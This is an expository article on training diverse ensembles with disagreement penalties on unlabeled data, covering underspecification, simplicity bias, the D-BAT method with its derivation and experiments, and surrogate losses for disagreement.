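# Disagreement objectives for training diverse ensembles on unlabeled data

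## Why ensemble members have to be pushed apart

An ensemble is a group of machine-learning models, called members, that learn the same task. A member may be a separate neural network or a head, which is a small output layer that shares one feature extractor with the other heads. The feature extractor is the large part of the network that turns a raw input into numbers the output layer can use. People usually build ensembles to reduce error, since the members make partly different mistakes and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. In the early 2020s, several research groups began training ensembles whose members would fit the same labels by different rules, so that if one rule failed on new data, another might still hold. To get such members, they added a penalty to training that rises when two members behave alike.

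### Labels that several rules fit

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the running example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both get every training label right. The two rules would label a photograph of a cow in the desert differently, but the training set has no such photograph. Data like these are underspecified, meaning that several different rules fit them equally well.

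The background here is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the source data (the labeled training examples) but stops predicting it once the distribution of inputs shifts. The correlation is complete in this example because the background predicts every source label correctly. Real datasets contain weaker correlations of this kind. Lee and colleagues cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do worse on patients who haven't been treated yet.

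The term "underspecification" comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that predictors with equal scores on held-out data from the training distribution often behave very differently in real-world use. The problem extends to systems that may learn an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

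Lee and colleagues make the idea exact with a near-optimal set. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions a model could represent, and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$ on the source distribution $p$. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The animal rule and the background rule both belong to this set. Any two functions in the set give nearly identical predictions on source data, so a validation set from the same source cannot help anyone choose between them. Most of the methods below therefore use unlabeled inputs, usually from a shifted distribution. They treat two functions as the same if their predictions match on every unlabeled input, which replaces the hard problem of comparing functions with comparing finite lists of predictions.

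### Why new random seeds find the same rule

Training the same network several times from different random starting weights is a poor way to explore the near-optimal set when one rule is much easier to learn than the others, because ordinary training does not sample the set evenly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights step by step on small batches of examples, tends to end at simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias.

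*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. For example, a feature needs one piece if a single straight cut separates its two classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

One test used images made by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a small photograph from CIFAR-10. The first class paired the digit zero with a car, and the second paired the digit one with a truck. Using the photographs alone, one standard network could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Yet when four standard architectures trained on the stacked images, all of them reached 100% using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged,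 while swapping the digits scrambled them. In a test on synthetic data, the networks relied on an easy feature that allowed 95% accuracy even though harder features allowed 100%, and they reached only about 95% on test data.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen during the training of a two-layer network. Each input has $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (exclusive or, XOR), a rule that no linear classifier can represent. The third coordinate equals the label in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples, so it serves as the shortcut. Early in training, the weights on the shortcut and on the intended feature both grow geometrically, but each step also gives the shortcut an additive push that is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, so the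 shortcut's weights become larger. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and with a wide margin. The loss on those examples then leaves little to correct, and the growth of the intended feature slows exponentially. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 1 on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0 where it does not. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

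The theorem holds with probability approaching 1 over the random starting weights and batches, so a second network with a new seed almost certainly learns the same shortcut. The theorem requires near-complete correlation, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. In simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learned XOR as well, using a separate group of neurons.

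Experiments with larger models gave the same result. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended the stacked images to four blocks, each from a different dataset and each predictive of the label. They trained 32 models at a time and repeated this five times. Every model used the MNIST digit, and none beat chance on tests where only one of the other blocks predicted the label. Adding popular regularizers did not change this.

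Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, in a version where every training waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background goes worst. Two independently trained members reached 34.8%, and two heads trained to differ reached 82.4%. They also gave the independent members the same step for picking the better one with a few labels, which raised the figure only to 36.0%. Picking cannot help when no member has learned to recognize the birds. (The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the second pair trained on unlabeled images in which birds and backgrounds mix freely.)

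Ordinary ensembles, whose members are trained independently, are still useful. D'Amour and colleagues showed that arbitrary training choices change how a network behaves on shifted data, though this variation seldom leads it to learn a much harder rule. When several features are about equally easy to learn, an ensemble of independently trained members can combine them, and Shah and colleagues suspect that this explains the usual gains from ensembles. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that independently trained ensembles performed much better than a single larger network on shifted image data. For language models, none of the diversity methods Yunis tried improved on independently trained ensembles.

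The strength of the bias also varies with the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features at more even rates. SGD did better when the spurious feature was a faint pixel, and Muon when the pixel was bright.

More data helps in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression. A network behaves as if it picked the rule that minimizes the length of the rule's own description plus the extra description needed for the labels it predicts badly. This second part grows with the number of examples, so a complex rule wins once there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up for its length. Under complete correlation, the complex rule predicts source labels no better than the easy one, so by this account extra examples never make up for its length.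 A penalty on similarity can help most in this case.

### The four-quadrant task

Lee and colleagues introduced an illustrative two-dimensional problem, and *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave it the form used here. Inputs are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square centered on the origin. The labeled points fill two opposite quadrants, with class 0 in the upper left and class 1 in the lower right. The other two quadrants contain no labeled points.

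| Quadrant | Source label | Vertical boundary (class 1 if $x_1 > 0$) | Horizontal boundary (class 1 if $x_2 < 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper right | none | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | none | 0 | 1 |

Both boundaries fit every label, as does any line through the origin that runs through the two unlabeled quadrants. The near-optimal set of such lines therefore spans a quarter-turn, from horizontal to vertical. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads with their penalty, the heads spread across the range of lines that fit the source data.

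Benoit and colleagues treat the vertical boundary as the intended rule and the horizontal one as spurious, and they assume that ordinary training finds the horizontal one. This assumption takes the place of simplicity bias, because the two boundaries are equally simple when measured by their number of straight pieces. Without the assumption, ordinary training tends toward a mixture of the two rules. In a three-dimensional version of the task, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three inputs, so new seeds again gave little variety.

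How much can be learned from an unlabeled set depends on where its points lie. Benoit and colleagues measure this with the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the spurious rule and the intended rule give the same label. If 100 unlabeled points are split evenly among the four quadrants, the rules agree on the 50 points in the upper left and lower right and disagree on the rest, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.2 if only 20 of the points lie in those two quadrants, and to 0 if none do.

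On the source data the ratio is 1, which is complete correlation. An unlabeled set with a ratio of 1 would be no use either, because the two rules would agree on every input. Computing the ratio requires knowing each input's intended label. Experimenters can set the ratio when they build a dataset, but someone with a real unlabeled set can only estimate it.

### The common objective

The methods share one training objective, up to scaling constants. For members $h_1, \dots, h_K$, Benoit and colleagues write it as

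$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K}\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(h_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} A(h_i, h_j).$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss of each member on the source labels. The second averages a penalty $A$ over all pairs of members, and $A$ is large when two members are alike. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the diversity weight. At $\alpha = 0$, separate networks have no influence on one another and the result is an ordinary ensemble. As $\alpha$ grows, the members differ more but fit the labels less well. On the four-quadrant task, the first sum confines each line to the quarter-turn and the penalty determines where in that range the lines settle, unless $\alpha$ is large enough to override the labels.

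The methods differ in what they count as alike:

- Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalize two members for predicting the same class on an unlabeled input.
- Lee and colleagues penalize the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled set, a measure of how much one prediction tells about the other, which is zero when the two are statistically independent.
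- Teney and colleagues penalize the alignment of input gradients, the derivatives that show which changes in the input a model's output responds to; they compute these at the training points and so need no unlabeled set.

### Averaging the members or choosing one

Ensemble members that differ can be used in two ways, each requiring different properties of the ensemble. One is to average their predictions, which works best when members are individually accurate and make unrelated errors. Suppose one member on the four-quadrant task has learned the vertical boundary and another the horizontal one. In the upper right quadrant, the first confidently predicts class 1 and the second class 0, so their average is an even split. Pagliardini and colleagues use that split as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. But the split is useless as a prediction, because it leaves the class undecided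 on exactly the inputs where the choice of rule matters.

The alternative is to keep one member and discard the rest. A member with a useless rule then does no harm, as long as another member has the right one. In the example, one labeled point from the upper right quadrant is enough to identify which member to keep. Lee and colleagues rank the unlabeled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, ask for labels on the top few (16 in most of their experiments), and keep the head that gets the most right. On the stacked digits and photographs, one label was enough. They also describe a way to choose a head without new labels, by showing a person which part of a training image each head responds to and letting them judge which part should matter.

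Teney and colleagues stress that their method is for choosing one ensemble member, not for averaging them, and that the choice needs information from outside the source distribution. Source validation data can't guide the choice because all models in the near-optimal set perform about equally well on it. Even with outside information, the choice can't succeed if no member learned the intended rule during training. Benoit and colleagues therefore focus on training and assume an oracle that always picks the best member. Accuracies reported this way are an upper limit for a user who has to choose with a handful of labels.

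## Penalizing agreement on unlabeled inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which trains one network in the ordinary way and then a second that fits the same labels but predicts different classes from the first on unlabeled inputs. They derived the penalty for agreement from domain adaptation theory, which studies how well a model trained on one distribution will do on another.

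### From an unknown error to a disagreement rate

Nobody can measure a model's error on shifted data without labels for those data. Measuring how often two models disagree there is easy, because it takes only their predictions. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, built a distance between distributions out of such comparisons. Write $\mathcal{L}_q(f,g)$ for the share of inputs from a distribution $q$ on which the functions $f$ and $g$ predict different classes. (Their definition covers other losses too.) The discrepancy distance between the source distribution $p$ and the shifted distribution $q$ is

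$$\operatorname{disc}(p,q) = \max_{f,g \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathcal{L}_p(f,g) - \mathcal{L}_q(f,g) \right|.$$

This is the largest change in disagreement rate between the two distributions across all pairs of functions. If it is small, two functions that agree on the source data cannot disagree much on the shifted data.

Mansour and colleagues proved that the error of a function $f$ on the shifted data is at most the sum of four terms:

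- the lowest error that any function in $\mathcal{F}$ reaches on the shifted data;
- the disagreement on source data between $f$ and the best function for the source data;
- the disagreement on source data between the best function for the source data and the best function for the shifted data;
- the discrepancy.

For D-BAT, Pagliardini and colleagues remove every term except the discrepancy by assuming that at least one function is right on both distributions, as the animal rule is for cows and camels. That function has the lowest possible error, zero, on both the source and the shifted data. Any member that fits all the source labels agrees with it on the source data.

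They also narrow the maximum. The original definition runs over all pairs of functions in $\mathcal{F}$, including functions that get the source labels badly wrong. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the general objection that such hopeless functions inflate the bound. D-BAT takes the maximum only over $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$, the functions that fit the source labels as well as possible, which is the near-optimal set with its tolerance at the minimum. The argument then takes three steps:

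1. Let $h_1$ be a trained member and $f_q$ the unknown correct labeling of the shifted data. The quantity of interest is the error $\mathcal{L}_q(h_1, f_q)$.
2. By the assumption, some function $h^{\star}$ in $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$ gives the same labels as $f_q$ on the shifted data, so $\mathcal{L}_q(h_1, f_q) = \mathcal{L}_q(h_1, h^{\star})$.
3. Since $h^{\star}$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$, its disagreement with $h_1$ cannot exceed the largest disagreement found there:

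$$\mathcal{L}_q(h_1, f_q) \;\le\; \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{F}^{\star}} \mathcal{L}_q(h_1, h_2).$$

The right-hand side contains no unknown labels. Computing it means searching for D-BAT's second member, a function that fits the source labels and disagrees with $h_1$ on as many unlabeled inputs as possible.

On the four-quadrant task, suppose the unlabeled points are spread evenly over the upper right and lower left quadrants and $h_1$ is the horizontal boundary. The vertical boundary fits the labels and disagrees with $h_1$ on every unlabeled point, so the bound is 100%. The true error is also 100% if the vertical boundary is the intended rule, but zero if the horizontal boundary is. The bound gives the worst-case error and can't be used to determine which rule is intended.

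The second member improves the ensemble's coverage of the possible boundaries. If the ensemble had only the horizontal boundary, the intended line might disagree with it on every unlabeled point. With both boundaries, every line in the quarter-turn matches at least one of them on at least half of the unlabeled points, and the diagonal is the worst case. Pagliardini and colleagues picture the ensemble this way, with members spread across $\mathcal{F}^{\star}$ so that one of them lies near the unknown right answer.

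The argument is much weaker for large neural networks than for straight lines. A flexible enough network can fit every source label and still produce any predictions on the unlabeled inputs, so the maximum is close to 100% whatever $h_1$ is. With two classes and $n$ unlabeled inputs, there are $2^n$ possible sets of predictions, and Benoit and colleagues point out that a few members cannot cover them. In practice, D-BAT depends on the same simplicity bias it is meant to counter. Pagliardini and colleagues say they aim to find the best rule among the few simplest ones, and they do not regard complex rules as better in themselves.

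### The penalty for two classes

Two changes turn the bound into something a network can optimize. The search minimizes agreement in place of maximizing disagreement, and the requirement that $h_2$ fit the source labels becomes a term in a weighted sum:

$$\min_{h_2}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(h_2) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[A_x(h_1,h_2)\big].$$

This is the common objective for two members with $h_1$ held fixed. For two classes, the penalty at an input $x$ is

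$$A_x(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two members give to class $y$. Imagine that each member picks a class at random according to its own probabilities. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two picks differ. (Other decreasing functions of this chance could serve as penalties too, and they would train differently.)

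Suppose the first member gives class 1 a probability of 90%. The penalty then depends on the second member as follows, using natural logarithms.

| Second member's probability for class 1 | Chance that the picks differ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (agrees) | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 50% (undecided) | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% (opposes) | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.20 |
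| 0% (opposes with certainty) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.11 |

The penalty falls by about 1.02 when the second member goes from agreeing with the first to being undecided, and by another 0.49 when it goes from undecided to firmly predicting the opposite class. Becoming undecided therefore removes most of the penalty.

The penalty also depends on the first member's confidence. If the first member gives class 1 a probability of 1, the penalty becomes $-\log p_2(0)$, the usual classification loss for an input labeled 0. Training the second member then amounts to ordinary training on the source data plus the unlabeled inputs, each labeled with the opposite of the first member's prediction. If the first member gives each class a probability of 0.5, the chance of different picks is 0.5 whatever the second member predicts, so the input has no effect on training.

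### More than two classes

With more classes, there is no single opposite to predict. Pagliardini and colleagues reduce the problem to two classes at each input. They take the class $\hat{y}$ that one member ranks highest, lump all the other classes together as "not $\hat{y}$", and apply the same formula:

$$A_x(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p_1(\hat{y})\,(1-p_2(\hat{y})) + (1-p_1(\hat{y}))\,p_2(\hat{y})\big).$$

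Suppose the first member gives a digit a 70% probability of being a 3, and the second member gives that class 10%. The probability that they differ is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the penalty is 0.42. The penalty does not depend on how the second member divides the remaining 90% among the other nine digits. Either member can supply $\hat{y}$, and both choices worked well in the experiments. The algorithm uses the class that the newest member predicts, because it then forms the two groups only once per input, however many earlier members there are.

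The penalty is less informative with more than two classes. With two classes, if the intended rule conflicts with the first member's rule on an input, disagreeing with the first member gives the intended label. With ten classes, disagreeing rules out only one class, so the second member has to learn from the source labels which of the other nine is right.

### Why the members train one after another

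D-BAT first trains $h_1$ on the source labels alone and then freezes its weights. The second member starts from random weights. At each training step, the algorithm draws labeled examples from the source data and inputs from the unlabeled set, computes the source loss plus $\alpha$ times the penalty, and updates the second member. Each later member is trained the same way, with the penalty averaged over its agreement with each earlier member.

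The derivation does not require training the members one after the other. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried an objective that trains both at once, with some success, but they found its training dynamics unstable. They compared the two procedures on a two-dimensional task in which a single straight line separates the classes and the alternative boundaries need several pieces. Sequential training produced the straight line and a different rule that was still fairly simple. Joint training produced two different rules, both more complex than the straight line. They consider losing the simplest solution a real drawback because nobody knows beforehand which feature is spurious, and the simplest rule may be the right one.

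D-BAT's members are also separate networks with no shared feature extractor, so the second network can learn a harder feature from the raw input even if the first discarded it because of simplicity bias. If they shared an extractor that had discarded the feature, no head on top of that extractor could recover it.

In sequential training, what later members learn depends on what the first member learned. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, argue that D-BAT does poorly when training has no strong preference for one rule, because the first member's boundary then tends to cut through the regions where the rules conflict. On the four-quadrant task, that boundary would be the diagonal. The second member can then lower its penalty equally well by turning toward the horizontal or the vertical boundary. A flexible network could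 also bend its boundary to disagree with the first member everywhere, which matches neither rule.

Their experiment on Waterbirds fits this account. In the standard version of the dataset, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. With bird labels only, D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy on birds and varied widely between runs, while one ordinary network reached 84.7%. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first member on background labels, D-BAT's second member reached 89.6%. They think the first member had learned a cleaner background rule, which gave the second a clearer rule to disagree with. Pagliardini and colleagues got 88.7% on the same dataset without background labels, so the training setup may partly explain the 60.2%. The size of the gain still suggests that the first member's rule matters a great deal.

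The sequential procedure is also slow because the members cannot train in parallel and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the ensemble size. Benoit and colleagues tested a rival method with 64 members but judged that the same test of D-BAT would take too much computation.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried D-BAT's penalty with parallel training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained five members, each consisting of the last two layers of a network whose other layers stayed frozen, and counted how many different classes the five predicted per image. With the penalty, the average on lightly corrupted photographs was 1.04, where 1 means that all members agree, compared with 1.09 for independently trained members. On images of objects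 outside the 1,000 classes, the penalty raised the average from 1.23 to 1.91. The frozen layers may have limited how far the members could differ, so this isn't a clean test of parallel training.

### A proof with two features

For a small idealized case, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that their penalty leads the second member to learn a different feature from the first. Each input has two binary features, color $c$ and shape $s$, and the label $y$ is also binary. Half of the source examples have $c = s = y = 0$ and the other half have $c = s = y = 1$, so color and shape predict the label equally well. The first member has learned to predict $c$ with certainty and ignore $s$. The unlabeled set contains the two remaining inputs, $(c,s) = (1,0)$ and $(c,s) = (0,1)$, in equal proportions.

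The claim is that a second member that fits the source labels and minimizes the penalty will predict $s$. On the source inputs it has no choice, since the labels require it to predict 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at $(1,1)$. On the unlabeled inputs, the first member predicts 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,1)$. Putting these certainties into the formula gives an average penalty of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p_2(0 \mid 1,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log p_2(1 \mid 0,1)\big].$$

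Neither term can be negative, and each is zero only when the probability inside it is 1. The minimum is therefore reached when the second member predicts 0 at $(1,0)$ and 1 at $(0,1)$.

| Color $c$ | Shape $s$ | First member | Second member | What fixes the second member's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | source label |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | source label |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | penalty |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | penalty |

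The second member's column is the same as the shape column, which completes the proof.

The theorem covers only the easiest possible unlabeled set, where color and shape conflict on every input, so the spurious ratio is 0. If the set also contained the input $(1,1)$, the first member would give class 1 a probability of 1 there, and the second would have to do the same to fit the source label. The penalty at that input would be $-\log 0$, which is infinite.

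### When the rules agree on some unlabeled inputs

Daniels and colleagues generalized this restriction. They showed that under D-BAT, the true pair of rules, such as color and shape, attains the lowest possible penalty only when the two rules conflict on every unlabeled input. If they agree on any input, some other pair of functions would score better by disagreeing there.

Benoit and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers on the four-quadrant task. When the first member uses the horizontal boundary and the spurious ratio is 0, D-BAT's second member uses the vertical boundary, as intended. As the ratio rises, the second member's boundary rotates past the vertical. At a ratio of 0.5, the second member is the exact reverse of the first and gets every source label wrong. Benoit and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points and saw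 behavior consistent with this result.

Both results concern what the penalty favors, and in training the source labels push back. The two-feature example shows how strongly. Suppose a share $r$ of the unlabeled inputs are ones where color and shape agree, split evenly between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At these inputs the second member has to trade the source loss against the penalty, and minimizing their sum gives the source label a probability of

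$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, this is two thirds. The second member is less confident than it should be, but it still predicts the right class as long as $\alpha r < 1$. Only the penalty applies on the conflicting inputs, so the member still follows shape there. In this idealized case, D-BAT can tolerate substantial agreement between the rules.

But the calculation treats each combination of features separately, whereas changing the output of a real network (or a straight line) for one combination also changes its output for others. When Benoit and colleagues varied the spurious ratio on stacked digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and became much less accurate as the ratio rose. Adjusting the diversity weight or adding members did not restore the lost accuracy. Across six image and text datasets, Daniels and colleagues also found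 that D-BAT did best when the rules conflicted on every unlabeled input.

The rule that matters here is the one the first member learned. Benoit and colleagues showed this with a multilayer perceptron and a ResNet18, a standard image network. They built a two-class task from CIFAR-10 with two spurious rules, one easier for the perceptron and the other easier for the ResNet18. Both rules fit all the training labels. They then chose unlabeled images on which the intended rule always conflicted with one spurious rule and was unrelated to the other. When the conflict was with the rule easier for the perceptron, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with perceptrons and 56.7% with ResNet18s. When it was with the rule easier for the ResNet18, the perceptrons fell to 55.4% and the ResNet18s rose to 77.0%. Since chance is 50%, an unlabeled set that is close to ideal for one architecture can be nearly useless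 for another.

### Tests on stacked images and colored digits

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets with complete correlation. In the first, each MNIST digit's color identifies its class. The second uses the stacked digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from Shah and colleagues, and the third replaces the photographs with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST. In the test images, the color or the digit is random, and the label follows the harder feature. Methods that retrain on a first model's errors cannot help on such data, because the first model gets every training example right.

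They trained two members each time and drew the unlabeled images either from the test distribution or from classes that appear in neither the training nor the test data, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | One ordinary network | D-BAT, unlabeled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabeled images from other classes |
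|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3 (27.1 with five classes) | 90.2 | 90.1 (five classes) |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digits and CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

The ordinary networks did little better than guessing, so they had learned almost nothing except the easy feature. D-BAT's second member clearly learned something else. The unlabeled sets in the middle column don't meet the theorem's condition, since a random digit agrees with the picture below it about half the time, giving a spurious ratio near 0.5. The method still worked well on clothing, but much less well on photographs. Telling cars from trucks is harder than telling coats from dresses, and these experiments cannot separate that difficulty from the effect of the ratio.

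These accuracies also depend on some labeled data from outside the source distribution, because Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better of the two members by its accuracy on a validation set in which the easy feature was random.

The last column is a harder test of the mechanism. A frog is neither a car nor a truck, so the intended rule has no right answer for a picture of one, and the spurious ratio is undefined. The penalty still prevents the second member from using the digit in the same way on every image, but it does not directly push that member toward the difference between cars and trucks. The member could even satisfy the penalty by detecting that the picture is unfamiliar and reversing the digit rule there. On clothing, D-BAT lost about 6 points compared with using unlabeled images from the test distribution. On photographs, it lost 15 and ended only 8 points above the ordinary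 network. The two figures for colored digits are nearly equal but hard to compare, because the version with other classes trains and tests on the digits 0 to 4 and takes its unlabeled images from 5 to 9.

When no suitable unlabeled set exists, the inputs could be generated instead. Pagliardini and colleagues generated them for a two-dimensional task by nudging training points toward places where the two ensemble members disagreed. They report that this approach fails for deep networks on complex inputs such as images, because a tiny change to an image can usually make two networks disagree without either relying on a new feature.

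On datasets without an artificially introduced complete correlation, D-BAT's gains varied. With unlabeled data from the test distribution, accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 86.0% to 88.7%. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in several visual styles, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, which was within the variation between runs. The largest gain was on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. A single ordinary network reached 80.3%, while D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabeled images from a different hospital. The best diversity weight on Camelyon17 was one millionth. Because the spurious features in these images are unknown, it is hard to tell which rule the second member learned to avoid.

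Pagliardini and colleagues also checked whether the disagreement carries over to inputs unlike anything in training. They trained ensembles of four on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as the unlabeled set, and tested on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, so every prediction was wrong. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. On the five training classes, the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate and the ordinary ones 92%.

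## Choosing a loss function for disagreement

In D-BAT's derivation, the second member should disagree with the first on as many unlabeled inputs as possible. Gradient descent cannot maximize this count directly. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A tiny change to the weights shifts the logits slightly but almost never changes which one is highest, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. Where a prediction flips, the count jumps and has no gradient.

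Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a differentiable function optimized in place of the count. A good surrogate has a gradient that pushes the members toward disagreement wherever they still agree, and its value is low only if their predictions differ. It must also let the members fit the source labels, because the optimizer minimizes the sum of both losses. With two classes, the ordinary classification loss with the label flipped meets all three requirements. For three or more classes, researchers have proposed several surrogates, including D-BAT's penalty.

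In the formulas below, $y$ is the class that the fixed first model predicts for an unlabeled input, and $K$ is the number of classes. The second model's logit for class $c$ is $s_c$, and its probability for that class is $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$.

### Losses built for detecting shifts and bounding errors

Two of the best-known surrogates come from work unrelated to training ensembles on different rules. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test whether a deployed classifier is receiving data it cannot handle. They train a second model to match the classifier on its training data and disagree with it on the new inputs, then repeat the procedure with fresh inputs from the original distribution. If disagreement is much higher on the new inputs, the test reports a harmful shift. With ten images from an unfamiliar hospital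 in Camelyon17, it detected the shift in 97% of trials at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 42% for the best rival method.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, upper-bound a classifier's error on shifted data without using labels for that data. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models as their disagreement rate on the unlabeled shifted inputs minus their disagreement rate on the source inputs. A classifier's error on the shifted data equals its source error plus its discrepancy with the correct labeling. Because that discrepancy is unknown, they replace it, as in D-BAT's derivation, with the largest discrepancy that a second model, the critic, can reach. They assume that the correct labeling's discrepancy is no larger. If the critic is trained with a poor surrogate loss, it falls short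 of the maximum and the error bound comes out too low.

D-BAT's objective also has a source term and a disagreement term, so a loss designed for shift detection, error bounds or ensembles can be used for the other two. But shift detection and error bounds need as much disagreement as possible, while an ensemble needs a second rule that might be right.

The simplest candidate is negated cross-entropy. Ordinary training on the label $y$ minimizes $-\log p_y$, so reversing the sign should drive the model away from $y$:

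$$\ell_{\text{neg}} = \log p_y.$$

Rosenfeld and Garg, who found this loss in earlier work by Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, object that a model can make it arbitrarily low while still agreeing on most inputs. Suppose there are 100 unlabeled inputs. One model agrees with near certainty on 99 of them and gives $y$ a probability of $e^{-1000}$ on the last, for an average loss of about −10. Another disagrees on all 100, giving $y$ a probability of 10% each time, but its average loss is higher, at about −2.3. The slope is also wrong, because the derivative with respect to $s_y$ is $1 - p_y$, which is close to zero when the model firmly agrees and largest when it already disagrees.

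Ginsberg and colleagues considered it unclear what a good objective for more than two classes would be. Their answer is the disagreement cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\text{DCE}} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y} \log p_c.$$

This loss is the average of the ordinary classification losses for the $K-1$ labels other than $y$. For models that do not learn by gradient descent, such as random forests, copying each unlabeled input $K-1$ times and giving each copy a different one of these labels and a weight of $1/(K-1)$ has the same effect. Unlike negated cross-entropy, the loss has a minimum, $\log(K-1)$, which a model reaches by giving $y$ no probability and dividing the probability evenly among the other classes.

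They also propose setting the weight on disagreement to $\lambda = 1/(n+1)$ for $n$ unlabeled inputs. If matching one source label earns 1 point and disagreeing on one unlabeled input earns $\lambda$ points, then disagreeing on all $n$ inputs earns less than matching one source label. This argument is exact for counts and only approximate for losses, but they report that the rule needed no tuning. It could be a starting point for the diversity weight in an ensemble.

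Rosenfeld and Garg proposed the disagreement logistic loss:

$$\ell_{\text{log}} = \frac{1}{\log 2}\,\log\!\left(1 + \exp\!\Big(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y} s_c\Big)\right).$$

The loss compares the logit for $y$ with the average of the other logits. If the model predicts $y$, then $s_y$ is at least as large as that average, so the exponent is at least zero and the loss is at least 1. The average loss over the unlabeled inputs is therefore at least the fraction on which the models agree, so pushing it toward zero forces them to disagree. The loss is also convex in the logits, so it has no suboptimal local minima with respect to them, though it may have some with respect to the weights of a deep network.

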